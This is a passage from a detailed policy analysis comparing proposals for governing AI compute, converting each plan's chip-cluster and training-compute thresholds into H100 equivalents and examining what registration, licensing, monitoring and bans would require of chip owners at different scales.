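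### Type of chip or size of cluster

Both plans would track chips by type, which would make it easier to find the small clusters that worry MIRI most. Sixteen H100s in an office come from one of a small number of factories, and if regulators had recorded the chips at the factory, they would know whom to ask about them. Regulators could also start tracking the chips before they were dispersed.

The drawback is that someone has to define an AI chip. Alexander offers a reassuring test based on price. An H100 costs about $40,000, so anything cheaper doesn't contain one. The same may not be true of other chips the rules would cover. The *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, uses a much broader definition. It counts any chip with a Total Processing Performance of at least 4,000, about a quarter of an H100's, and a performance density (that score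 divided by the chip's area) of at least 4.

The best consumer hardware may already qualify. If a gaming PC has a third of an H100's capacity, the top of MIRI's range, its score is about 5,300. It would also pass the density test unless its chip were over 1.5 times the size of an H100's. Plan A might well use a narrower definition, but a threshold just below the H100 would exclude much useful AI hardware, and manufacturers could design chips to fall slightly under it.

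The table shows how the definition in *AI 2027* and MIRI's cluster threshold would treat the same hardware.

| Hardware | By type of chip (at least 4,000 each) | By size of cluster (more than 16 H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 in an office | Covered | Exempt |
| 1,000 H100s, ten at each of 100 unconnected sites | Covered | Exempt unless the owner combines them |
| 10,000 slower AI chips in one building, each a tenth as fast as an H100 | Exempt | Covered |

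The third row shows the main reason to count clusters. Together those chips are as fast as 1,000 H100s, and they could train a large model if they were well connected. MIRI's exemption for small sets also spares the owner of a single H100 any paperwork. A government could use both methods by keeping a register of all AI chips and setting stricter rules for large clusters.

American export policy, which already controls the most advanced types of chip, is moving in that direction. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reported that the department issued an interim rule on remote access to such chips in November 2026. UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*, which relays a TechCrunch report from before the rule's release, said officials were expected to apply it to foreign data centres or networks that can provide more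 than 12 million units of Total Processing Performance. That is about 750 H100s. The rule is meant to stop Chinese and other restricted companies from renting chips they can't buy, so the figure is not an estimate of how much compute is dangerous.

Chip makers are also starting to track their products after sale. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, NVIDIA will require specialist AI cloud companies outside the US to install a tool that checks the identity and location of their chips. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. It is encouraging for both plans, but these owners have agreed to cooperate, and a smuggler would not install it.

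Regulators can also classify chips by what they do instead of how fast they are. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed that manufacturers stop making chips that can train new models for about ten years and make "inference-only" chips instead. Wesley Holliday, one of the researchers, says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that these would run existing models efficiently but restrict the operations that training needs. If such chips withstand attempts to modify them, governments could let people own any number of them, and cluster size would matter much less for new hardware.

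### Is Plan A a surveillance state?

Several critics of Plan A say its chip rules would amount to an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Alexander replies that the rules apply to chip factories and very large companies, and that governments inspect many other industries without spying on the whole population.

Alexander's main comparison is with controlled substances, such as the anxiety drug Xanax. American manufacturers and pharmacies that handle these drugs must register, accept inspections and keep their stock secure. Alexander, who prescribes them, says the system produces a lot of paperwork and occasional crippling shortages but hasn't made the United States a dystopia. Chip factories should be easier to regulate, since there are fewer of them and larger companies own them.

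The comparison works well for factories and buyers. It understates Alexander's case in one respect, because pharmacies must enter each sale of a controlled drug in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. Plan A has no equivalent surveillance of individuals who use a chatbot or own a laptop. Alexander adds that the plan would require consumer AI services to keep no data about users' conversations.

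The analogy works less well for the rest of the plan. Drug regulators can tolerate some leakage because a few stolen pills don't undermine the system, but a few thousand missing chips might. A diverted chip can also keep working for years, long after a pill would have been used up. Governments would therefore have a stronger reason to search hard for missing chips than for missing Xanax. Alexander himself says that enforcing the ban on cocaine led to no-knock raids and stop-and-frisk searches. Efforts to recover smuggled chips could end up looking more like that than like pharmacy inspections, though a working cluster is much harder to conceal than drugs.

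Drug regulation has no counterpart to the remote halt, since no foreign government can remotely disable an American pharmacy's stock. The halt would give two governments direct power over a technology that much of the economy may come to depend on, even if they never looked at anyone's data.

Alexander also argues that the US already has similar rules, several of which he says the Trump administration enacted in January 2026 without objection from Plan A's critics. They include customer checks, security requirements and outside testing of chips. But these requirements were conditions for an export licence. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that the export rule made it easier to sell certain chips to China, by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exporters who met the conditions.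 An American company buying chips for a data centre in Texas did not have to meet them. Plan A would require that company to register and admit inspectors, so the existing rules are a weaker precedent than Alexander suggests.

Alexander guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by only a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing speed falls by about 30 percent a year. At that rate, a 5 percent increase would cancel about seven weeks of price declines. His estimate covers the cost of compliance, but not the scarcity that a production quota or a low compute ceiling would create. He also guesses that chip making would go from being about as heavily regulated as the average American industry to being among the most heavily regulated 5 percent.

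After 2030, the US and China would forbid companies to train new open-weight models, which Alexander accepts is a real loss of freedom. Companies would instead have to publish their research so that others with enough compute could build comparable models. No official would search anyone's computer for older models. Alexander suspects that companies may stop giving away their best models by then anyway, because training them will cost too much.

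Publishing the research is supposed to prevent a few companies or governments from controlling the best AI. It also weakens chip tracking, since anyone with undeclared chips could use a more efficient training method once it was published. Several readers of *AI 2040* raised versions of this worry, and one wanted to restrict publication. One of the plan's authors replied that restricting it would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

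Alexander is less confident than the authors that openness would survive. A government could adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power, such as the ban on open-weight models, but leave out the duty to publish research. That government would then have a register of AI chips and a way to switch them off, and outsiders would have lost their main means of catching up.

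## The thresholds in one unit, and what each would cover today

Plan A and the Compute Pause Button propose no cluster size or training limit of their own. The other plans do, but some count chips, some count operations per second, and some count total operations. To turn a speed into chips, divide it by the speed of one H100 at dense FP16:

10^18 FLOP/s ÷ 990 trillion FLOP/s = about 1,010 H100s

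The two speeds in Keep the Future Human, 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP/s, are therefore about 63 and 6,300 times MIRI's limit of 16.

Converting a cap on training compute into a number of chips requires a fixed running time, such as a year. At the 50 percent utilisation that Scher and colleagues assume, one H100 performs about 1.56 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so about 64 H100s would reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP in that time.

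| Plan and rule | Original figure | Equivalent at 16 bits | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, monitoring | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 H100s | Hardware in a cluster |
| ControlAI, licence | 10^17 FLOP/s | 101 H100s | Hardware in a data centre |
| Aguirre, stronger verification | 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,010 H100s | Hardware in a fast-networked cluster |
| Aguirre, reporting | 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,010 H100s | A model's running speed |
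| A Narrow Path, ban | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10,100 H100s | Processing speed |
| Aguirre, ban | 10^20 FLOP/s | 101,000 H100s | A model's running speed |
| American order of 2023, reporting | 10^20 FLOP/s | 101,000 H100s | Hardware in one data centre |
| MIRI, approval | 10^22 FLOP | 0.64 H100s for a year | A training run |
| MIRI and Miotti's treaty, ban | 10^24 FLOP | 64 H100s for a year | A training run |
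| ControlAI, licence; Aguirre, reporting | 10^25 FLOP | 640 H100s for a year | A training run |
| Aguirre and A Narrow Path, ban | 10^27 FLOP | 64,000 H100s for a year | A training run |

The table's two bans for *A Narrow Path* come from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), in which two researchers at the Existential Risk Observatory compare eight proposals. They call a threshold "strict" if crossing it is illegal and "regulated" if crossing it requires a licence or monitoring. For *A Narrow Path*, they list the regulated figures from ControlAI's licensing documents and strict figures a hundred times higher. The strict training limit is a significant addition because ControlAI's American scheme has no such limit.

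Three plans set one training threshold for oversight and another for a ban, and in all three the ban threshold is a hundred times the oversight threshold. Nobody gives a reason for that ratio, and it may just reflect a preference for round numbers.

Koopmanschap and Barten list the bans at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP/s together, but these may not limit the same thing. Aguirre's ban applies to a running AI system, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't specify whether the ban in *A Narrow Path* applies to a system or to a whole data centre. They also list 10^25 FLOP as the Compute Pause Button's ban on training, although that plan, which Koopmanschap co-wrote, gives the figure only as an example.

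These conversions assume dense FP16, which ControlAI's documents don't specify. If its proposed regulator measured speed at FP8 with sparsity, the licensing requirement would start at about 25 H100s, only about one and a half times MIRI's threshold.

### Training times across the plans

The next table shows how long a cluster at each threshold would take to reach the main training limits, at FP16 and 50 percent utilisation.

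| Cluster | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 4 years | 40 years | 4,000 years |
| 10^17 FLOP/s (101 H100s) | 8 months | 6 years | 630 years |
| 10^18 FLOP/s (1,010 H100s) | 23 days | 8 months | 63 years |
| 10^19 FLOP/s (10,100 H100s) | 2 days | 23 days | 6 years |
| 10^20 FLOP/s (101,000 H100s) | 6 hours | 2 days | 8 months |

A hardware threshold from one plan can be useless for enforcing a training cap from another. A cluster just small enough to avoid Aguirre's stronger verification could break MIRI's training ban in a little over three weeks. A cluster at MIRI's threshold of 16 H100s would need 40 years to reach the total computation at which Aguirre would first require a report, so a government that wanted Aguirre's training limits would gain very little from searching for clusters that small.

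Training in FP8 instead of FP16 halves every time in the table, which is why MIRI's estimate for 16 H100s is two years instead of four. But if the regulator also measures hardware at FP8, a threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s allows only 505 H100s, and the run takes as long as before. The shorter times are therefore a problem only if developers train at a lower precision than the regulator uses to measure their chips. MIRI's calculation already accounts for this, but the other plans leave the issue to whoever writes the detailed rules.

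### From one server to the largest sites

The table below converts each threshold into equipment that a company could buy. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt per H100. This exceeds the chip's own 700 watts because other parts of a server also draw power.

| Threshold | Eight-chip H100 servers needed to exceed it | GB200 racks needed to exceed it | Power with H100s |
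|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 3 | 1 | 16 kilowatts |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 13 | 1 | 100 kilowatts |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 127 | 6 | 1 megawatt |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | About 1,260 | 56 | 10 megawatts |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | About 12,600 | 556 | 100 megawatts |

MIRI's and ControlAI's thresholds are ten H100 servers apart, but they are effectively the same for a buyer of GB200 racks.

ControlAI's threshold is close to the size of several academic systems. State of AI's *Compute Index*, an investor-run list of large AI systems, lists 440 A100s for Delta at the University of Illinois, 416 for Jean Zay in France and 352 for ASPIRE 2A in Singapore. NVIDIA rates the A100, the generation before the H100, at 312 trillion dense FP16 operations per second, about a third of the H100's speed. The three systems' A100s alone equal about 139, 131 and 111 H100s. All three systems would need a compute licence, though ASPIRE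 2A exceeds the threshold by only 10 percent.

The index also lists 16 A100s for Gadi, an Australian supercomputer. They equal five H100s and on their own would be exempt from MIRI's monitoring. But MIRI's draft covers every supercomputer, so it would presumably cover them as part of Gadi.

Aguirre's verification threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s would not cover the three smaller academic systems, again counting only their A100s. It would cover commercial clusters such as ChronoScale, which has 6,144 H100s, and the largest public research machines. State of AI lists 10,752 GH200 chips for Alps in Switzerland and 23,536 for JUPITER in Germany, and each chip's AI processor is about as fast as an H100. Both machines also exceed 10^19 FLOP/s, so if the ban that Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to *A Narrow Path* applies to whole data centres, both would be illegal unless their owners got an exemption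 or removed some chips.

SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, the index's largest entry from the H100's generation, has 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, which run at the same speed. Its total is about twice the threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s in the American order of 2023, so the order would have required its owner to report it.

Aguirre's ban uses the same number but probably wouldn't cover Colossus 1, since unconnected copies of a model count separately. A model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on only a few, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. A copy on eight H100s would run at about 1/12,600 of Aguirre's cap.

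### Which sites an outsider could recognise

The thresholds also differ in how easily an outsider could tell that a building exceeds them. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the cooling equipment at three sizes:

- A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container. Its air conditioning looks like the units on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.
- At 1,000, operators commonly use air-cooled chillers, which also stand outside hotels, hospitals and supermarkets.
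- At 10,000, the site needs cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant. The building might cover only 2,000 square metres, and very few buildings that small have cooling towers.

Joshua Clymer's classifier for satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four below it. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than a public research project. Still, the result suggests that a threshold of 10^19 FLOP/s would be much easier to enforce with satellites than one of 10^18. Below that, inspectors would depend mainly on records and informants.

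Even a threshold of 10^19 FLOP/s might be evaded. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if an owner actively conceals the site.

### How many clusters exceed each threshold

Public data don't allow a precise count, but the State of AI entries give a rough picture. The next table covers the four academic systems with A100s and the ten largest clusters of H100-generation chips, including two at Meta with 24,576 H100s each.

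| Threshold | Clusters above it, out of 14 | Share of the 14 clusters' combined speed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 13 | Over 99.9% |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 13 | Over 99.9% |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | 9 | 98.5% |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | 1 | 46% |

Raising the threshold from 16 H100s to 10^18 FLOP/s reduces the number of clusters covered from 13 to 10 but hardly changes the share of computing power covered. This supports Barnett's claim that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance. A government that only wanted to watch most of the world's computing power could therefore set a high threshold and inspect few sites.

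But the sample greatly understates how many small clusters exist. It also leaves out NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips and Google's and Amazon's own chips. The 14 clusters together equal about 436,000 H100s. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimates that companies have sold or delivered the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. The sample covers at most 3 percent of that total.

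Epoch AI's larger dataset, *GPU clusters*, has a similar gap. It covered an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance in March 2025. Reporting varies between companies and sectors, and the dataset gives only anonymous, rounded figures for Chinese systems. Epoch AI still thinks the overall distribution is broadly representative.

Epoch AI's dataset leaves out most of the smallest clusters by design. Epoch says it includes a cluster only if, when it began operating, it had at least 1 percent of the theoretical performance of the largest known cluster. Once a site like Colossus 1 existed, the minimum was about 2,000 H100s. A new cluster at MIRI's threshold, ControlAI's threshold or Aguirre's verification threshold would be too small to be included. Epoch's count can therefore help with the thresholds of 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP/s, but it is little help with the three lower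 ones.

Data on power use also gives a rough idea of how many places an inspector might have to consider. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, though many of these don't house AI chips. At a threshold of 10^19 FLOP/s, an inspector would have perhaps a thousand sites to consider. At ControlAI's 10^17, there could be tens of thousands, and a cluster might also be in an ordinary building, since millions of commercial customers use about as much electricity as 100 H100s.

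Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but has found the facilities for only 15 percent, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. About 1.1 million of the untraced chips are in the category for China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

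If those million chips were all H100s, they could fill nine clusters larger than 10^20 FLOP/s, and someone would probably notice most of those clusters. They could also fill 62,500 clusters of 16 chips each, all lawful under MIRI's plan as long as nobody combined them. So the same gap in the records is much more serious for a plan with a low threshold.

### Why the numbers are so far apart

The factor of 6,300 between MIRI's 16 chips and Aguirre's 10^20 FLOP/s exaggerates their disagreement, because monitoring of hardware starts at MIRI's threshold, whereas running an AI system becomes illegal at Aguirre's. MIRI sets no upper limit on the size of a monitored data centre, so Colossus 1 could keep all its chips under MIRI's plan, though its owner could no longer use them to train frontier models.

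Aguirre's closest equivalent to MIRI's threshold is 10^18 FLOP/s, where his stronger verification of clusters starts. That is a hundredth of the threshold for his ban and 63 times MIRI's limit.

Most of the remaining difference comes from how capable a model each author is willing to allow, since Aguirre's threshold for banning training is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. Barnett explains why someone might choose the lower number. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, or substantially help to develop another model that could, either as it is or after being modified. This category is much wider than superintelligence, so a ban needs a lower threshold to cover all of it.

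Barnett also thinks it will be too late for hardware limits once such a model exists. States might never be able to prove to one another that they had deleted every copy, and a few chips could run one. No plausible cluster threshold would stop that, so MIRI concentrates on preventing the training of such models. Aguirre relies more on liability and licensing for models below his cap.

*Taking control* (2023), a paper on policies against extinction risk, argues for a moratorium above 10^24 FLOP because some AI systems already used as much computing power as a human brain and performed at or above human level on difficult cognitive tasks. It adds that a ban would leave most of the field alone, since the vast majority of AI development needed far less than 10^24 FLOP. MIRI proposes the same threshold but bases it mainly on the size of models that people already use without catastrophe. The agreement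 is therefore weaker evidence for 10^24 than two independent calculations of where danger begins would be.

The plans also allow different safety margins, meaning how long a cluster just below the hardware threshold would take to reach the training ban. The relationship is:

hardware threshold = training ban ÷ (utilisation × safety margin in seconds)

At FP16 and 50 percent utilisation, MIRI's margin is four years and Aguirre's is 63, about 16 times as long. Aguirre could have raised his verification threshold to about 16,000 H100s and still had MIRI's margin, while MIRI would have had to lower its threshold to a single H100 to match his.

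ControlAI is closer to MIRI on both counts. Its training threshold is ten times higher than MIRI's ban, and its hardware threshold is about six times higher than MIRI's. An unlicensed data centre would need about six years to reach the training threshold. But that threshold is for a licence, while MIRI's is for a ban. If the ban in *A Narrow Path* is 10^27 FLOP, the same data centre would need 630 years to reach it, by far the widest margin in any of the plans.

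These margins are calculated, and only Scher and colleagues derive a hardware threshold this way. The full factor of 6,300 for Aguirre's plan is the hundredfold difference between verification and a ban, multiplied by the thousandfold difference in the training limit and divided by 16 for his longer safety margin. A negotiator trying to reconcile the two plans would therefore make the most progress by settling the training limit first. If both sides accepted a training limit of 10^25 FLOP and a safety margin of four years, for example, the hardware threshold would be 160 H100s.

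## What crossing a threshold triggers: registration, permission or prohibition

Negotiators who agreed on a threshold would still have to decide what an owner must do after exceeding it. Suppose a company keeps 8 H100s in one building and expands to 100, then 2,000, then 150,000, all on a fast network. The table shows what each plan's hardware rules would require at each size.

| H100s owned | MIRI's draft | Keep the Future Human | ControlAI's licensing scheme | Miotti's treaty |
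|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing, on conditions | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 100 | Declared and monitored facility | Nothing | Nothing at FP16, a licence at FP8 | Probably nothing |
| 2,000 | Declared and monitored facility | Regular permission from a governor | A licence | Perhaps a report by the state |
| 150,000 | Declared and monitored facility | Regular permission from a governor | A licence | A report by the state |

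The bans apply mostly to training and running models, and none of these rules forbids the company from owning the chips. Some of the training rules affect even the smallest operator. The training times below assume FP16 and 50 percent utilisation.

### Eight chips

A company with 8 H100s is below MIRI's proposed limit and may keep the chips in its own office, as long as it doesn't combine them into a larger cluster, move them to avoid monitoring or use them for prohibited training.

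Officials might still know about the chips. Scher and colleagues want governments to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. Article V also requires 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, followed by approval from the coalition's technical body, with no exception for small sets. Read literally, this means the company would need international approval to sell two chips to a neighboring firm. This is probably an oversight, because the notes to the article say that the draft does not go as far as registering and tracking every such sale.

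The training rules apply regardless of how much hardware the company has. Its 8 chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in 29 days, and a longer run would need approval. Before such a run began, the company's government would have to give the technical body an estimate of the total computation and supervised access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would then have to approve the run in writing, on site, and either side could refuse.

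A company whose hardware nobody monitors would therefore have to invite foreign inspectors into its office. It would probably stop just short of 10^22 FLOP instead, or rent time in a declared facility. It could also break the rule and hope nobody noticed, but the legal risk would be large because Article II treats unauthorised AI development that violates the training limits as an attempt to create superintelligence. That presumption makes sense for a government with a secret data centre, but it is harsh on a small company that lets a run continue a week too long.

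Miotti's treaty would affect the company sooner. Eight H100s reach its Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP in about three days, if regulators count 16-bit operations. Above that threshold, the company would be subject to the treaty's safeguards, which could include probabilistic risk assessments, predictions of dangerous capabilities and outside audits. A training run of that size costs about a thousand dollars by MIRI's estimate of training costs, so an audit would almost certainly cost more than the run itself.

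The company would need 80 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the level at which Aguirre's reporting rules begin. But the safety standards in Keep the Future Human also depend on whether a system is strong in autonomy, generality or intelligence. A developer must register any system that is strong in two of these. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and video games, is one of Aguirre's examples of a system strong in both generality and intelligence. The developer of a similar system would have to register it, and could not release it without independent audits and an approved safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe enough), however few chips it used.

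### A hundred chips

The move from 8 chips to 100 matters most under MIRI's draft, because the company now owns a covered cluster. Its government has 120 days from the start of the agreement to bring the cluster into a declared facility and send the technical body a register. The register lists the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers and describes how they are connected, and the government must update it at least every 90 days. These duties fall on states, but a state could fulfil them only by demanding the same information from owners.

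The company could not avoid the rule by spreading its chips across seven offices with 14 or 15 in each, because Article V forbids splitting up a cluster so that it no longer counts as one.

The company could still own its chips even if they had to move to a larger facility. But Scher and colleagues also suggest that the US government could consolidate the chips using its power to take private property for public purposes. The government would then have to pay compensation, and the company would presumably lose ownership.

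Monitoring inside the facility is continuous. The technical body could use inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. It could also rerun some of the company's jobs to check that the company described them truthfully. It could make training difficult by requiring slow connections between chips or limiting the chips' speed.

If none of these methods gave enough assurance, the company would have to switch its chips off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. MIRI's hardware rule is therefore closer to permission than to registration, because a company could comply with every request and still lose the use of its chips if nobody had found a reliable way to monitor them.

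Scher and colleagues cite as precedents American slaughterhouses, which cannot operate without government inspectors on site, and nuclear power plants, each of which has two resident inspectors. These show that a business can function under constant observation. But those inspectors work for the company's own government, while under MIRI's draft some would also come from a rival power. The draft allows less intrusive methods at sensitive sites, such as military data centres, though other countries might see this as unfair.

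If the company wanted to sell its chips, it could expect approval for a buyer in a member state and refusal for a buyer anywhere else.

The other plans would hardly affect a company of this size. At FP16, two more chips would take it over ControlAI's licensing threshold.

### Two thousand chips

A company with 2,000 H100s needs regular permission from Aguirre's governor to keep computing. Keep the Future Human places the duty to make this work first on the chip manufacturer, which must equip its chips to send the governor measurements of their activity and requests to continue.

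The governor is by default the seller of the chips, so the buyer would probably depend on NVIDIA rather than a ministry. That may be practical, but a seller has a reason to approve its customers' requests, and Aguirre does not list the grounds for refusing one. As a partial remedy, a footnote to Keep the Future Human suggests that the chips could require signed messages from several governors out of a larger group, so that no single company or government controlled them.

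This oversight could also be less intrusive than MIRI's. Aguirre says the governor could receive only measurements, with no access to the company's data or models, whereas MIRI's inspectors would read the training code. As a result, the governor would know how much computation the company used but much less about its purpose.

Aguirre also proposes that American regulators keep a database of training runs. Within about a year, any company operating in the United States would have to register runs that it expected to exceed 10^25 FLOP. Our company would need its whole cluster for almost four months to reach that total, so it would not have to register most of its runs.

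Under ControlAI's scheme, the company would need a compute licence for its data centre and a training licence for any run above 10^25 FLOP. Oversight would continue after licensing, because the regulator would be responsible for the safety of models before, during and after development. A licence would not permit certain dangerous capabilities, such as unauthorised replication. ControlAI's brief for national governments also mentions "general intelligence benchmarks" alongside compute thresholds. If exceeding a benchmark were enough by itself to trigger the rules, they could also apply to a very capable model that needed little computation.

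*A Narrow Path* would let the authorities ask either the developer or the compute provider to shut down a model in an emergency. One reader objected that a shutdown would be so costly for these companies that they might hesitate. The reader suggested letting the regulator shut models down directly and letting companies sue for damages if it did so needlessly, then concluded that the plan's proposed hardware controls were probably meant to give the regulator this power eventually. Aguirre's metering also avoids the hesitation, because the chips stop unless the governor acts to keep them running.

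### 150,000 chips

At this size, the company could break every training ban in these plans. It would pass 10^24 FLOP in less than four hours and 10^27 in about five months.

MIRI's draft would still let the company keep all 150,000 chips in a monitored data centre, where it could run existing models for its customers or do work unrelated to AI. The company could also apply to the technical body for an exemption from the training limits. The body could grant exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its head considers safe, unless the United States or China objected. These exemptions could allow supervised training runs above 10^24 FLOP, so the company might get permission to train a very large model on medical scans but not a better general-purpose chatbot.

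Under Aguirre's plan, the company could train a general-purpose model up to 10^27 FLOP, but the conditions would become stricter as the model became more capable. Keep the Future Human divides systems into five risk tiers:

| Tier | System | Required before training | Required before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one of them | Nothing | Depends on risk and use, and may include an approved safety case |
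| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approved safety and security plan | Approved safety case that guarantees limits on risk, plus safeguards such as a permanent off-switch |
| RT-4 | Above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP/s in operation | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Aguirre considers GPT-4 strong only in generality, which puts it in RT-1. Its developer would need nothing under the tiers before training it, but would still have to register the run because, by Aguirre's estimate, it exceeded 10^25 FLOP. The tiers and the compute rules apply separately, so a developer has to check both.

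RT-4 has no exemption for narrow systems. A protein-folding model that took more than 10^27 FLOP would be illegal under Aguirre's plan, even if everyone agreed it was harmless. MIRI's technical body could approve the same model. However, Aguirre's cap is so high that few narrow models are likely to reach it.

He would also forbid the company from running all its chips as one AI system, because their combined speed is about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

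Miotti's treaty would let the company keep its chips but would greatly limit the models it could run on them, because it bans even the possession of models above 10^24 FLOP. The ban covers both civilian and military systems, with no medical or scientific exemption.

### Do these plans ban large clusters?

The next table lists separately the acts that each plan restricts, so readers can check whether proposals like these are bans on large computing clusters, as people sometimes describe them.

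| Plan | Owning chips | Location | Running models | Training models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Lawful in member states | Declared facility required above 16 H100-equivalents | Existing models allowed under monitoring | Approval above 10^22 FLOP, ban above 10^24 |
| Keep the Future Human | Lawful | No general restriction | Ban above 10^20 FLOP/s for one system | Registration above 10^25 FLOP, ban above 10^27 |
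| ControlAI's licensing scheme | Lawful, with a licence to operate above 10^17 FLOP/s | No restriction | Licence for applications of licensed models | Licence above 10^25 FLOP |
| Miotti's treaty | Lawful, with reports by states | No restriction | Ban for models above 10^24 FLOP | Safeguards above 10^21 FLOP, ban above 10^24 |

MIRI's draft, Aguirre's plan and the treaty do not ban large clusters outright for companies in member states. MIRI's draft comes closest. Scher and colleagues write that the coalition "prohibits large concentrations of chips", but only outside monitored facilities. A company could therefore legally run a cluster of 150,000 H100s in a declared data centre, although a cluster of 17 would be illegal in an ordinary office.

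The rules differ for countries that don't join. Under Article I of MIRI's draft, only members may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. The coalition would generally refuse to sell chips to other countries, and could go beyond sanctions if one of them appeared to be building superintelligence. A large cluster in a non-member state is therefore the clearest case in which the coalition would consider the hardware itself unlawful.

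Koopmanschap and Barten list *A Narrow Path* as proposing a ban at 10^19 FLOP/s. If that ban applies to whole data centres, the proposal may be another exception. But ControlAI does not oppose large data centres in general, since Leahy and Alfour reject a ban on building new ones in the United States.

The description is partly true of the economic effects. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a company that bought 150,000 H100s to train frontier models would keep the chips but lose its main reason for having them. It could rent them out for other work, but many other companies would be trying to do the same. A critic could fairly say that MIRI's plan would make some large clusters unprofitable.

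### Is registration enough?

Registration alone would be much less of a burden on owners. A company with 100 H100s would tell an authority what it had and where, then carry on as before. It would not have to move its chips, slow down their connections or let foreign inspectors read its code.

States would probably also find registration easier to accept. Governments that disagree about the danger of a 10^25 FLOP model can still exchange lists of data centres. The 1991 START I treaty included a similar, classified agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to exchange the coordinates of strategic weapons. Scher and colleagues cite this precedent and observe that restrictive treaties often begin with declarations. Their staged plan starts with transparency and confidence-building measures.

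A register would also be useful without a ban. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance* presents an international chip registry and reports of training compute as ways to give governments more visibility into AI development. If governments later decided on a halt, they would already know which sites to inspect.

Some proposals, such as the one described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, combine a register with further controls. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, recommends a treaty that would subject AI development above a compute threshold to oversight. Such a treaty would go further than registration but would not set a size at which training becomes illegal.

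MIRI objects that rivals would not believe each other's declarations. Scher and colleagues expect some owners to refuse to submit their chips voluntarily, and they think that even willing governments would remain suspicious, with China and the United States each assuming that the other was hiding chips. They warn that this could undermine the whole agreement. A government that expects its rival to cheat has a reason to keep some chips in reserve.

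Remote controls would not solve this problem yet. Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors must locate chips before they can verify what the chips are doing. If a control depended on a firmware update, an owner at an unknown location could decline to install it.

This argument is strong against voluntary declarations between states but weaker against compulsory registration within one country. A government can compare a company's declaration with the chip seller's records, send someone to count the chips and fine the company for lying. No higher authority can do this to the American or Chinese government, so each must rely on its own ability to check the other's declarations.

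MIRI's draft also depends on declarations but adds ways to check them. Governments could request challenge inspections (visits to sites they find suspicious), demand records of who had held each chip, and protect whistleblowers. The Chemical Weapons Convention also combines declarations with inspections. States have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities under it, and inspectors have verified that most were destroyed.

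This makes a false declaration riskier but does not rule one out. Scher and colleagues accept that their measures might not give enough assurance if a government deliberately undermined the search for chips on its own territory.

Even an accurate register might not leave enough time to prevent a violation. If our company truthfully declared 150,000 H100s, it could still exceed MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP in an afternoon, before officials could realistically respond. Reaching Aguirre's cap of 10^27 would take five months. A duty to register clusters and training runs, combined with an emergency power to stop a run, could therefore do much to enforce Aguirre's cap but would be far too slow for MIRI's. Continuous monitoring therefore matters much more in a plan with a low limit.

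### Who can change or lift the bans

Under MIRI's draft, the technical body proposes permanent changes to the limits, and any member of the Executive Council can veto them, so neither the United States nor China could raise the 10^24 FLOP limit against the other's wishes.

One government could also use its veto to block stricter rules, for example if training methods improved and the technical body wanted to lower the limit permanently. Adding countries to the council would make the agreement more representative, but each new member would also have a veto.

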